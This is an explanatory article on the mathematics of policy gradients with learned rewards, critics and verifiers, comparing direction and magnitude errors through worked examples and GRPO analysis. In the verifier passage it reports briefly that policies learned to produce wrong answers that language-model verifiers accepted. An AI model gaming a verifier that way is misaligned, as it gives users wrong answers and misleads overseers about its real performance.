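# Direction and magnitude errors in policy gradients computed from a learned objective

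## Policy gradients and learned objectives

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the program's parameters to increase that reward. Many methods compute the adjustment from a policy gradient, a vector with one number for each parameter. The gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises expected reward fastest. Engineers use policy gradients to train simulated robots to walk and large language models to solve mathematical problems.

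The reward an engineer wants is often too slow or too expensive to measure at every step, so training uses a learned objective instead. Errors in that objective can give the policy gradient the wrong direction, the wrong magnitude, or both. One argument from 2024 is that a wrong direction is worse, because following a gradient of the wrong magnitude still climbs the right objective. How far that is true depends on how the gradient is computed.

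### The policy gradient

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each situation, or state, s. In a language model the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the parameters θ are the weights of the network. One run of the policy from start to finish is a trajectory τ, with total reward R(τ). The true objective J(θ) is the average of R(τ) over all the trajectories that a policy with parameters θ might produce. Gradient ascent repeats one step:

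θ_new = θ_old + α g, where g = ∇J(θ) and α is a step size.

The awkward part is finding g. A unit test passes or fails, and nobody can differentiate "pass" with respect to a network weight. What does vary smoothly with θ is the probability P(τ) of each trajectory. Since the derivative of log x is 1/x, ∇P(τ) equals P(τ) ∇log P(τ), and so

∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇P(τ) = Σ P(τ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ)].

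OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its introductory course on the subject, carries the derivation one step further. P(τ) is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, and the environment's do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient:

g = E[R(τ) × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

This is the score-function form, named after the statistical term for the gradient of a log-probability. It requires no knowledge of how the environment works. To estimate the gradient, one runs the policy N times, multiplies each trajectory's score by its reward, and averages the results. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named the method REINFORCE and proved that its average update points in a direction that raises expected reward.

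Williams's simplest case has one parameter θ and two actions. The policy picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and B otherwise. The score is 1 − p when the policy picks A and −p when it picks B. Suppose p is 0.25, A earns a reward of 6 and B earns 4. Then J = 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.5. Picking A contributes 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 to the gradient estimate, and picking B contributes 4 × (−0.25) = −1. The average is 0.25 × 4.5 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.375, which is positive, so θ should rise, making A more likely.

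The average is right, but three in four trials give −1, which pushes θ the wrong way. B is the worse action, but its reward is positive, so each time the policy samples B, the update makes B more likely.

### Baselines and advantages

The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward before multiplying. Stanford's *Policy Gradients*, a set of course slides, gives the example of a robot rewarded for moving forward. If its four trials are a forward fall, a slow stumble, a steady walk and a run, all four earn positive reward, so the raw gradient encourages all of them, including the fall. Subtracting the average reward makes the values for the below-average trials negative, so the gradient discourages them.

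Subtracting b does not disturb the expected gradient, because the average score is zero. Probabilities sum to 1 whatever θ is, so the gradient of their sum is 0, and that gradient is exactly E[∇log π]. In the example, 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × (−0.25) = 0. Any multiple of zero is still zero, so b can be any number at all, and it may vary from state to state, provided it does not depend on the action the policy then picks. What b does change is the scatter of the individual trials:

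| Baseline b | Contribution of a trial with A | Contribution of a trial with B | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | −1.00 | 0.375 | 5.67 |
| 2.25 | 2.81 | −0.44 | 0.375 | 1.98 |
| 4.5 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.19 |

When the baseline b is 4.5, the policy's true average reward, both kinds of trial move θ in the right direction, and the variance is one-thirtieth of its value without a baseline.

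The reward left after subtracting that average is the advantage. For tasks with many steps, let Q(s, a) be the expected future reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) the expected future reward from s when the policy chooses the action. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Here it is 1.5 for action A and −0.5 for action B. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, point out that weighting scores by the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance, but that the advantage is not known and must be estimated.

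### Where something learned enters

From here on, g is the true gradient and ĝ is the vector that training uses in its place. Ĵ is the learned objective that training optimizes instead of J. Four kinds of learned or imperfect signal enter ĝ.

A critic is a network trained to predict V(s). It can enter the sum in two places, and they are not equally dangerous. Ignoring any discount on later rewards, one estimate of the advantage is

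−V(sₜ) + (the rewards of the next k steps) + V(sₜ₊ₖ).

The V at the front is a baseline, and an error in it doesn't change the average gradient. The V at the back replaces later rewards with a prediction, which is called bootstrapping, and an error there does shift the average. Schulman and colleagues blend the estimates for different k using a parameter λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the estimate uses only real rewards, so the critic's errors don't shift the average gradient. At λ = 0 it uses one real reward and relies on the critic for everything after that. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that critics on a simulated walking task fitted their training targets well but missed the true value by about 50%. The baseline in the middle row of the table is wrong by the same proportion and still removes most of the variance. This is consistent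 with the paper's training results, in which agents without a baseline ended up with almost ten times less reward.

A learned model of the environment predicts the next state and reward, so the agent can train on simulated trajectories. Small prediction errors can accumulate over successive steps, and a model whose predictions are nearly correct can still have the wrong derivatives.

A reward model is a network trained to score responses, usually from comparisons between pairs of them. It can give high scores to responses nobody wanted, and the risk grows as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. For this reason, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes training a language model for mathematics, includes a variant of its method that keeps retraining the reward model.

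A verifier is an automatic check, such as an answer key or a set of unit tests, that gives a response a reward of 1 or 0. It can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based verifiers for mathematics. More than 99% of the answers these verifiers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers, often because the format was unusual. Verifiers built from language models accepted many of those answers, but in some training runs the policy learned to produce wrong answers that they accepted too.

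A reward model with inaccurate scores can still give an accurate gradient. In the two-action example, the expected gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards, so only the difference matters. A reward model that scores A at 106 and B at 104 is 100 too high on both but gives exactly the right expected gradient. Scores of 12 and 8 give 0.75, which has the right sign but twice the right magnitude. A model that correctly scores A at 6 but scores B at 7 gives −0.1875, and training on it makes the better action less likely. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, similarly observe that a critic has to be accurate about the relative values of the actions within each state rather than their absolute values.

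### Direction and length

With a single parameter a gradient can only point up or down. With two or more it can also be partly right. The usual measure is the cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle φ between the two vectors:

cos φ = (g · ĝ) / (|g| |ĝ|),

where g · ĝ is the inner product (multiply matching entries and add) and |g| is the length of g. The lengths divide out, so the measure depends on direction alone.

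Let g = (3, 4), which has length 5. The estimate (6, 8) has cosine similarity 1 with g and twice its length, so it is wrong only in magnitude. The estimate (4, 3) has the right length, but its inner product with g is 24, which gives a cosine of 24/25 = 0.96 and an angle of about 16 degrees. The estimate (4, −3) has inner product 0 with g, so the two are perpendicular and a tiny step along the estimate does not change the reward, to a first approximation. The estimate (3, −4) has a cosine of −0.28 and an angle of about 106 degrees.

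If the angle between ĝ and the gradient of J is more than 90 degrees, the direction is "opposed", and a small step along ĝ lowers J. Below 90 degrees, their inner product is positive, which, as Sutton and colleagues note, is enough for improvement. This is guaranteed only for small steps, and the improvement may be small when the angle is close to 90 degrees.

### Bias and variance

An estimate can be off because the trials happened to be unlucky, or because it would be off however many trials one ran. The bias is the second part, b = E[ĝ] − g (from here on b is this vector and no longer the baseline). If V now stands for the variance of a single trial's estimate, a batch that averages B independent trials has expected squared error

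E|ĝ − g|² = |b|² + V/B,

as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, set it out. A larger batch shrinks the second term and does nothing to the first. With the reward model that scores B at 7, a million trials only pin down −0.1875 more precisely. Schulman and colleagues call bias "more pernicious" than variance on these grounds: even with unlimited samples it can leave training at a solution that is not so much as a local optimum.

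Bias and variance can each affect both the direction and the length of a gradient estimate. Doubling every reward biases the gradient but doesn't change its direction. An unbiased estimator can still produce batch after batch that points well away from g, because only the average over many batches is right. The noise scale ν compares this noise with the signal. It is the variance of a single trial's estimate divided by the squared length of its mean, so a batch of ν trials has as much noise as signal. In the two-action example, ν is about 40 with no baseline and 1.3 with the best baseline in the table, so using that baseline requires far fewer trials for the same ratio of noise to signal.

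### GRPO and Adam

Critics for language models are expensive, since the critic is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without one. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses (64 in that work), a reward model or verifier scores them, and response i gets the advantage

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

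Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If 4 of 8 responses are correct, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If 7 of 8 are correct, the correct ones get about +0.38 each and the wrong one gets −2.65. If all eight have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts, and a variant called Dr. GRPO omits this division.

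The group mean is not quite a valid baseline, because it includes each response's own reward. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the expected gradient estimate from G responses is (1 − 1/G) times the true gradient. With 64 responses, it is 1.6% too short, but its direction is correct.

Most training also passes the gradient through an optimiser, commonly Adam or a close relative, before updating the parameters. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares, and moves the parameter by about α m/√v, where α is the learning rate. Kingma and Ba (2014) show in *Adam* that multiplying every gradient by a constant c multiplies both m and √v by c, so the constant cancels, and that the step for each parameter stays roughly within α. The cancellation is exact only if c stays the same throughout training. With the usual settings,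 v averages over roughly a thousand steps, so a sudden change in gradient scale affects the step size until v adjusts. Adam also changes the gradient's direction slightly. On its first step with the gradient (3, 4), it moves both parameters by α, along (1, 1), which has cosine similarity 0.99 with the gradient. Wei and colleagues say that Adam and the newer optimiser Muon are both nearly insensitive to gradient length, and give this as their reason for comparing training methods by the direction of their gradients.

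## Why direction is said to matter more, and how far that holds

In *vMFER*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots with several critics at once. Each critic gives its own gradient for the same piece of experience, and the gradients often disagree. Zhu and colleagues chose a measure of this disagreement that ignores magnitude because, they write, "an incorrect gradient descent direction is less acceptable than an incorrect magnitude". In an appendix, they explain that a wrong direction means "invalid optimization of the actual objective", while a wrong magnitude "still optimizes the objective".

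They give no further argument and no proof, and none of their experiments compares agents whose gradients have the wrong direction with agents whose gradients have the wrong magnitude.

Another reason given for ranking direction above length is that optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients anyway. Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a controller with a single parameter, where the direction of the gradient is just its sign, and considered the sign more relevant than the size for this reason. Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient*, makes the same point about deep learning in general. In his mathematical analysis every update has the same length, so a better direction is the only way to learn faster. He calls this a useful idealization of large-scale training.

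Whether the optimiser argument holds depends on which optimiser is used. If Zhu and colleagues' argument is right, it should also hold for plain gradient ascent, and a short calculation shows how much of it does.

### What one step gains

Suppose that J is L-smooth, which means that moving the parameters by a distance x changes the gradient of J by at most Lx. The constant L limits how sharply J can curve. Now take a step from θ to θ + αĝ. At the start of the step, the slope of J along ĝ is g · ĝ. By the time the parameters reach θ + tĝ they have moved a distance t|ĝ|, so the slope is still at least g · ĝ − Lt|ĝ|². Adding up the slopes from t = 0 to t = α gives

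J(θ + αĝ) − J(θ) ≥ α |g| |ĝ| cos φ − (L/2) α² |ĝ|².

The first term is proportional to α and the second to α², so the first term dominates when α is small. The first term has the same sign as cos φ.

Suppose first that ĝ has the right direction but the wrong length, so that ĝ = cg for some positive number c. A step of size α along ĝ is then the same as a step of size αc along g, so dividing α by c removes the error, however large or small c is. If a learned objective's gradient is always the same positive multiple of the true one, only the learning rate has to change, and with Adam even that is hardly necessary. Zhu and colleagues are right about magnitude in this case.

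If the direction is opposed, the first term is negative, so every sufficiently small step lowers J. A longer step might still happen to land somewhere higher, on the far side of a valley. If J is concave, however, every positive step along ĝ lowers J, because a concave function never rises above its tangent planes. Reversing ĝ would work, but an engineer would already have to know that the angle was above 90 degrees.

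The claim that a wrong direction makes an update invalid is too strong for most wrong directions, which still partly agree with the true gradient g. For example, a direction 60 degrees from g is wrong, but because cos 60° is 0.5, a short step along it still improves the actual objective J, at half the rate of an equally long step along g.

The inequality also gives the cost when α is free to vary. Its right-hand side is largest at α = |g| cos φ / (L|ĝ|), where it equals

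|g|² cos² φ / (2L).

With the best step size, the guaranteed gain depends on the direction of the estimate ĝ but not on its length, and it falls with the square of the cosine.

| Angle φ between ĝ and g | First-order gain from a step of the same length | Guaranteed gain with the best step size |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 87% | 75% |
| 60° | 50% | 25% |
| 80° | 17% | 3% |
| 90° | 0 | none |
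| 120° | −50% | none |

When the estimated gradient is 80 degrees from the true gradient, J still increases, but it takes about 33 steps to guarantee the gain that one step along the true gradient would guarantee. Past 90 degrees, more steps lower J.

The repair for magnitude works only if the same positive factor applies to the whole vector. If each entry has its own factor, the direction changes. For example, doubling only the second entry of (3, 4) gives (3, 8), which points 16 degrees away. If all the factors are positive, the vector's inner product with g is a sum of positive terms, so the vector turns by less than 90 degrees, though it can come close.

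Scaling each prompt's gradient by a different factor is more dangerous than scaling them all by the same one, because the gradients of two prompts can conflict. Suppose one prompt contributes +3 to a parameter's gradient and another contributes −2, so the true gradient is +1. Doubling the second contribution changes the sum to −1, which has the wrong sign even though each contribution still has the right one. GRPO scales each prompt separately in this way when it divides by the standard deviation. The division changes only the magnitude of a single prompt's gradient, but it can change the direction of the gradient for a batch.

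In practice ĝ is also noisy. The expected gain uses the average of ĝ in the first term and the average of |ĝ|² in the second. Noise therefore affects the expected gain only through the second term, and a smaller step size reduces that effect. Bias enters through the first term, and reducing the step size does not correct the angle it creates between the average ĝ and the true gradient.

### Errors that shrink with the gradient and errors that do not

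A step that improves J does not guarantee that training will reach the optimum. The true gradient shrinks as training approaches an optimum, and what happens there depends on whether the error shrinks too.

Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, give the standard treatment. SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the same procedure as gradient ascent with sampled gradients, except that it minimizes a loss, which here is −J. They assume that the bias b satisfies

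|b|² ≤ m|g|² + ζ², with m below 1.

The term m|g|² allows an error in proportion to the gradient, and ζ² allows an error of constant size. Suppose that the noise has variance at most σ² and the step size α is at most 1/L. Then the expected gain from one step is at least

(α/2)(1 − m)|g|² − (α/2)ζ² − (α²L/2)σ².

Adding this up over T steps limits the average of |g|² during training to at most

2F/(αT(1 − m)) + αLσ²/(1 − m) + ζ²/(1 − m),

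where F is the difference between the best possible J and the J at the start. More training shrinks the first term, and smaller steps shrink the second. Neither of them affects the third.

The factor 1 − m limits how far the error b can turn the gradient g. If b is at most √m times as long as g, the largest possible angle between g and g + b has a sine of √m. The squared cosine is therefore at least 1 − m, the quantity in the last column of the table. An error half as long as the gradient (m = 0.25) can turn it by at most 30 degrees, and m = 0.75 allows up to 60 degrees. The angle stays below 90 degrees because m is below 1.

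When ζ is zero, the average estimated gradient never points against the true gradient, and training can bring the true gradient arbitrarily close to zero. Training takes longer than with an unbiased estimate, by a factor of 1/(1 − m) without noise and up to 1/(1 − m)² when noise dominates.

Ajalloeian and Stich also tried a rather extreme error of this kind. When engineers train one network on many machines, they sometimes save communication by keeping only the largest entries of the gradient and setting the rest to zero. With 1% of the entries left, the cosine similarity to the full gradient is at least √0.01 = 0.1, which permits an angle of up to 84 degrees. An image classifier trained this way still reached the same final training error as one trained on full gradients, only more slowly. Keeping a random 1% slowed training much more. (The classifiers used momentum, a running average of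 past gradients that the theorem does not cover.)

A limit on the length of the error is stricter than necessary. An estimate ten times too long has an error nine times the length of g, so it violates the condition above for any m below 1 once g is long compared with ζ, and yet its direction is perfect. Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues (2023), in *A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD*, compared eight sets of assumptions from earlier work and proved convergence results under a ninth that is weaker than all of them. On the bias, it requires only that

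g · E[ĝ] ≥ β|g|² − c

for some constants β and c, with β above zero in the convergence theorem. A separate condition limits the average squared length of ĝ, and that limit determines how small the steps must be. Demidovich and colleagues point out in a footnote that the length condition alone is not enough, since ĝ = −g satisfies it and training on −g generally diverges. When c is zero, this is close to a formal version of what Zhu and colleagues claim. The length of ĝ can be wrong by a large factor if the step size allows for it, but the inner product of its average with g has to stay positive until g itself is zero. The constant β then adds something that the claim leaves out, because it rules out estimates that become too short relative to g. When c is above zero, the inner product may be zero or negative where g is short. The price is a term c/β in the limit on |g|², which neither more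 training nor smaller steps can shrink.

Suppose the error b has constant size. The inner product of the true gradient g with the computed gradient g + b is |g|² + g · b. Near an optimum, the first term shrinks with the square of |g| but the second only in proportion to |g|, so an error that was harmless at the start of training can reverse the gradient near the end. If b has length 1, it can turn the gradient by at most 0.6 degrees when g has length 100, and by at most 30 degrees when g has length 2. Once g is shorter than 1, the inner product can be negative, which means the computed gradient points against the true one.

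A critic can easily produce this kind of error. According to *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025), an error in the critic's values biases the policy gradient in proportion to that error. The critic's error need not shrink as the true gradient does, so it is safer to count it towards ζ unless the critic keeps improving. *Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent under Local Geometry, with Application to Data-Driven LQR* (2026) covers the case where the critic does improve, treating bias as something an engineer can drive to zero, for example by collecting more data. If the bias stays fixed in size, gradient methods in general are guaranteed only to reach a neighbourhood of the optimum.

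Bias still affects optimisers that rescale the gradient. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (Surendran, Fermanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to Adagrad and RMSProp, two relatives of Adam, and its bounds also contain a term for the bias. When Adagrad was tested on a small problem with ten parameters, a constant bias continued to affect training, but when the bias at step n was n^(−1/4), training converged at the same rate as with no bias.

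Some learned rewards produce an error proportional to the true gradient. In the two-action example of the previous section, the expected gradient is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards, whether the rewards are true or learned. As the probability of one action approaches 1, the true and estimated gradients both approach zero, but their ratio stays the same. A reward model that ranks the two actions correctly therefore leads the policy all the way to the better action, however inaccurate its scores are.

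### When the learned objective has its optimum elsewhere

A constant error often means that the learned objective has its peak in a slightly different place. Take two parameters and let

J(θ) = −½|θ|² and Ĵ(θ) = −½|θ − d|², with d = (1, 0).

J is highest at the origin and Ĵ is highest at d. The gradients are g = −θ and ĝ = d − θ, so the error ĝ − g always equals d, which has length 1. Training on Ĵ starts at (−3, 0) with α = 0.1, and the second parameter stays at zero.

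| Step | First parameter | True objective J | Learned objective Ĵ | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.00 | −4.50 | −8.00 | 1 |
| 5 | −1.36 | −0.93 | −2.79 | 1 |
| 13 | −0.02 | −0.00 | −0.52 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.51 | −0.13 | −0.12 | −1 |
| 40 | 0.94 | −0.44 | −0.00 | −1 |
| limit | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0 | undefined |

For the first 13 steps, following the learned objective raises J from −4.5 almost to zero. Every later step lowers J, which ends at −0.5. An engineer who watched only Ĵ would see it improve at every step. Training longer or averaging more samples would not help, and a smaller step size would only delay the decline.

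The two gradients are opposed when their inner product, |θ|² − θ · d, is negative, which happens exactly when θ lies inside the circle whose diameter joins the origin and d. On the circle itself the gradients are perpendicular, except at the ends of that diameter, where one of them is zero. Halving the distance between the two peaks halves the diameter of the circle.

Training that starts on the other side, at (4, 0), never enters the circle. Both gradients point left, so the cosine similarity is 1 at every step. J rises from −8 to −0.5, but training stops at d because ĝ has shrunk to zero, while g still has length 1. Training therefore fails to reach the optimum of J even though only the magnitude of ĝ is wrong. At a point x on this path, ĝ is 1 − 1/x times g, and no fixed step size can compensate for this factor because it falls to zero at x = 1. The condition of Demidovich and colleagues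 excludes this case only if c is zero; with c above zero, it can admit the case but guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The claim that a rescaled gradient "still optimizes the objective" therefore holds only if the scaling factor stays well above zero.

Both runs end with the worst result that the theorem of Ajalloeian and Stich allows. With m = 0 and ζ = 1, the theorem allows |g|² to remain at 1, and |g|² equals 1 at d.

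The damage can be much greater on other objectives, because the theorem limits the length of the gradient and not the loss in J. Ajalloeian and Stich give an example that, with its sign flipped to match the notation here, is a J with a rounded peak at zero and slopes of +1 to the left of the rounded part and −1 to the right. A constant error of +2 makes the estimated gradient +1 on the right, so θ increases forever, whatever the step size. The theorem still holds, but its bound is uninformative because the gradient of this J is never longer than 1.

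### An update that is not the gradient of anything

In all these examples ĝ is the gradient of some objective, even if it is the wrong one. A very common policy-gradient update is not the gradient of any objective. This is true even when all the values are exact, so the learned signal is not the cause.

Many methods discount later rewards, so that a reward t steps into an episode counts only γᵗ times its value, for some γ between 0 and 1. The gradient of the discounted objective is

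E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Q(sₜ, aₜ)],

where Q discounts the rewards that come after step t. The factor γᵗ in front reduces the weight of later decisions. Most programs keep the discount inside Q and leave out the factor in front. Nota and Thomas (2020), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, whose current version dates from October 2026, examined the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library. All eight left out the factor, and only one of the eight accompanying papers acknowledged it.

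Nota and Thomas proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their example has two decisions. In the first state the agent continues with probability p₁ or stops. If it continues, it collects a reward of 1 with probability p₂ or gets nothing. Each probability has its own parameter, θ₁ or θ₂. The discounted objective is γp₁p₂, and the two entries of the common update are

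γp₁′p₂ and p₁p₂′,

where the prime marks a derivative. If these were the entries of a gradient, the derivative of the first entry with respect to θ₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to θ₁, because the order of differentiation makes no difference. But the first derivative is γp₁′p₂′ and the second is p₁′p₂′, and these differ whenever γ is below 1.

This alone does no harm, because the update in the example is the true gradient with its second entry divided by γ. Each entry is multiplied by a positive factor, so the update never points against the true gradient.

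The harm appears when decisions share a parameter. In a second example, one parameter sets the probability p of choosing action 1 in every state. At the first decision, action 1 earns +1 and action 2 earns −1. At the next decision, action 1 earns −2 and leads to a reward of +100, while action 2 earns +2 and leads to −100. Always choosing action 1 is best, whether judged by the first reward or by the total.

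When γ is 0, only the first reward counts, and the true gradient is 2p(1 − p), which is positive. The common update gives the second decision full weight but ignores the ±100 that follows, which adds −4p(1 − p). The sum is −2p(1 − p), which points opposite to the true gradient for every value of p. As with the two conflicting prompts, two terms conflict and one has the wrong weight. Training drives the policy towards always choosing action 2, which gives a discounted return of −1 and a total return of −99, both the lowest possible.

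A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist for values of 0.99 and higher in tasks with long horizons. They limit their result to the exact expected update in tasks that end, with data from the current policy. It does not automatically apply to algorithms that reuse old data or add terms to encourage varied behaviour, and they leave open why methods that omit the factor work so well in practice.

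*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives part of the answer. It first considers tabular policies, which have a separate parameter for every action in every state. Omitting the factor then changes only the weight on each state, which multiplies that state's entries in the gradient by a positive number, so the direction cannot become opposed to the true gradient. The paper proves that such a policy still approaches the best possible value of J with any constant step size, assuming, among other things, that training can start in any state.

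Their guarantee is weaker for policies that share parameters between states, as neural networks do. They show that the two updates, once put on the same scale, differ by at most a constant times 1 − γ. This bound has the form of the constant error ζ, so the guarantee is again only a neighbourhood, but an engineer can shrink it by choosing γ close to 1. At γ = 0 the guarantee is very weak, so it does not contradict the example of Nota and Thomas.

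Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks on three small control tasks. The common update and the corrected one generally behaved more alike as γ approached 1. At lower values of γ, the common update sometimes learned faster, though in some settings the corrected one improved faster at first. The section on learned reward models covers errors that help. GRPO in its usual form avoids the common update's error because it gives every token in a response the same advantage. This amounts to setting γ = 1, where the missing factor equals 1 and the two updates are the same.

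## When an error in magnitude does harm

An error in the gradient's length does almost no harm if it is a constant positive factor and the optimiser discards length, as Adam and Muon nearly do. In their simulated control tasks, Wei and colleagues divided each gradient by its length and moved the parameters a distance of 0.001 in that direction. To a first approximation, such a step gains 0.001 |g| cos φ, whatever the length of ĝ.

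Adam does not always cancel a constant factor in the gradient's length. Its step is α m/(√v + ε), where ε is a constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. When √v is small compared with ε, the step shrinks along with the gradient. This is rarely a concern. A gradient of length 1 spread evenly over 4 billion parameters has entries of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, so it would have to be about a thousand times shorter before ε mattered. Clipping is more likely to cause a problem. In their language-model runs, Wei and colleagues shortened any gradient longer than 1 to length 1 before passing it to Adam. With this clipping, making every gradient ten times longer changes which batches get shortened, so the gradients Adam receives are no longer all scaled by the same factor.

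### Steps that are too long

Plain gradient ascent takes steps proportional to ĝ, so if ĝ is too long, the step is too long. For example, the objective J = −½|θ|² has gradient g = −θ. If ĝ = cg and the step size is α = 0.5, each step multiplies θ by 1 − 0.5c.

| Factor c | θ after one step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95θ | takes 14 steps to halve the distance to the optimum |
| 1 | 0.5θ | halves the distance at every step |
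| 2 | 0 | reaches the optimum in one step |
| 3 | −0.5θ | crosses the optimum and halves the distance at every step |
| 4 | −θ | jumps back and forth forever |
| 5 | −1.5θ | moves further away at every step |

A gradient three times too long does as well as a correct one, but one five times too long makes the ascent diverge, although its cosine similarity with g is 1 at every step. For this J, L is 1 in the previous section's step inequality, so the guaranteed gain is negative when αc exceeds 2.

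Dividing α by five would correct the last row if c stayed at 5. A factor that changes during training is harder to handle, even with Adam, because v adjusts slowly. If a parameter's gradient has been steady for a long time and suddenly becomes five times larger, the parameter's steps grow to about 3.7 times their normal length after about 25 updates, and are still 1.2 times their normal length after 1,000.

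Steps of a fixed length cannot diverge in this way, but they cannot settle either. On the same J with one parameter, steps of length 0.5 from θ = 0.7 lead to 0.2 and then alternate between −0.3 and 0.2 forever. Plain gradient ascent settles because its steps shrink with the gradient near the optimum. If an optimiser discards the gradient's length, its steps don't shrink on their own, so the engineer has to reduce the step size on a schedule.

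In reinforcement learning, a long step also changes the data, because the policy picks the actions it will learn from next. In the two-action example, A earns 6, B earns 4 and the policy picks A a quarter of the time. One trial of B without a baseline contributes −1 to the gradient, which with α = 1 lowers the probability of A from 0.25 to 0.11. If the gradient is ten times too long, the probability falls to 0.000015, and the policy will take about 66,000 trials on average to pick A again.

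Jordan, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cliff of Overcommitment with Policy Gradient Step Sizes*, found the same kind of failure in a small two-dimensional world with a nearby goal worth 1 and a distant goal worth 10. They drew 800 step sizes at random between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁴ and counted how many updates each run needed to find a nearly optimal policy, up to a limit of 2,000. Training with steps smaller than the best size was slower but usually succeeded, while with larger steps training times rose steeply and many runs failed. The best step size was close to the sizes at which runs began to fail, so a gradient can be only slightly too long before training is at risk. With plain gradient ascent, an engineer who is unsure of the length of ĝ is therefore better off choosing steps that may be too short than steps that may be too long.

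In most of the failed runs, the policy had become nearly deterministic too early. Successful runs also overshot at times and lost reward, but they recovered as long as the policy still varied its actions. Jordan and colleagues conclude that checking each step for an improvement in J is not enough, because a policy can improve by committing entirely to any action better than its average, and it then stops exploring. They saw the same cliff with PPO, a widely used method that limits how far each update can move the policy, both in the small world and on a simulated four-legged robot. Optimisers such as RMSprop and Adam made the good step sizes more similar across problems, but the step sizes still needed tuning. Some neural-network policies failed even with small steps, and Jordan and colleagues can only speculate about why.

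### Different factors for different prompts

Unequal scaling can reverse a batch's gradient when prompts conflict, as the previous section showed. No optimiser can correct this, because it receives only the sum of the prompts' gradients. Suppose two prompts contribute g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.8, 0.1), so the true sum is (0.2, 0.1). Doubling only g₂ changes the sum to (−0.6, 0.2), which is at an angle of 135 degrees to the true sum. Scaling g₂ by any factor above 4/3 makes this angle greater than 90 degrees.

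If no two prompts' gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, any sum of them with positive weights has a non-negative inner product with the true sum.

GRPO scales the gradients of different prompts by unequal factors when it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing training problems, proves that for rewards of 0 and 1 this division does not change the expected direction of each prompt's gradient. By its Theorem 4.2, the expected GRPO gradient for a prompt is a positive multiple of ∇p whenever the pass rate p, the probability that a response is correct, is strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the current policy writes at least two independent responses to the prompt, and it leaves out clipping and any penalty term.

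The proof uses the average score, ∇log π, of correct responses and of incorrect ones. Because p is the expected reward, correct responses have an average score of ∇p/p. The average over all responses is zero, so incorrect responses have an average score of −∇p/(1 − p). With only two possible rewards, the advantages in a group depend only on how many responses are correct. In a group with both kinds, correct responses get a positive advantage and incorrect ones a negative advantage, so on average both move the policy in the direction of ∇p.

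The size of the multiple is easiest to see for large groups. The rewards then have standard deviation √(p(1 − p)), so the expected gradient is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). The weight on the prompt is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show which objective has this gradient. The derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is

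2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)),

so GRPO climbs the sum of 2 arcsin √p over the prompts, while J is the average of p itself. The two can disagree. Suppose an update raises one prompt's pass rate from 1% to 2% and lowers another's from 50% to 46%. The average pass rate falls from 25.5% to 24%. The first prompt's arcsine term rises by 0.083 and the second's falls by 0.080, so the objective that GRPO climbs goes up.

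The effect is considerably weaker in real groups, because they are finite. If the small constant that GRPO adds to the denominator is set to zero, the formula of Yang and colleagues gives a group of size G the weight E[√(n(G − n))] / (G p(1 − p)), where n is the number of correct responses and E is the average over n. As p approaches zero, this weight approaches √(G − 1) instead of infinity.

| Pass rate p | Weight, very large groups | Weight, groups of 64 | Weight, groups of 8 |
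|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 2.6 |
| close to 0 | no limit | 7.9 | 2.6 |

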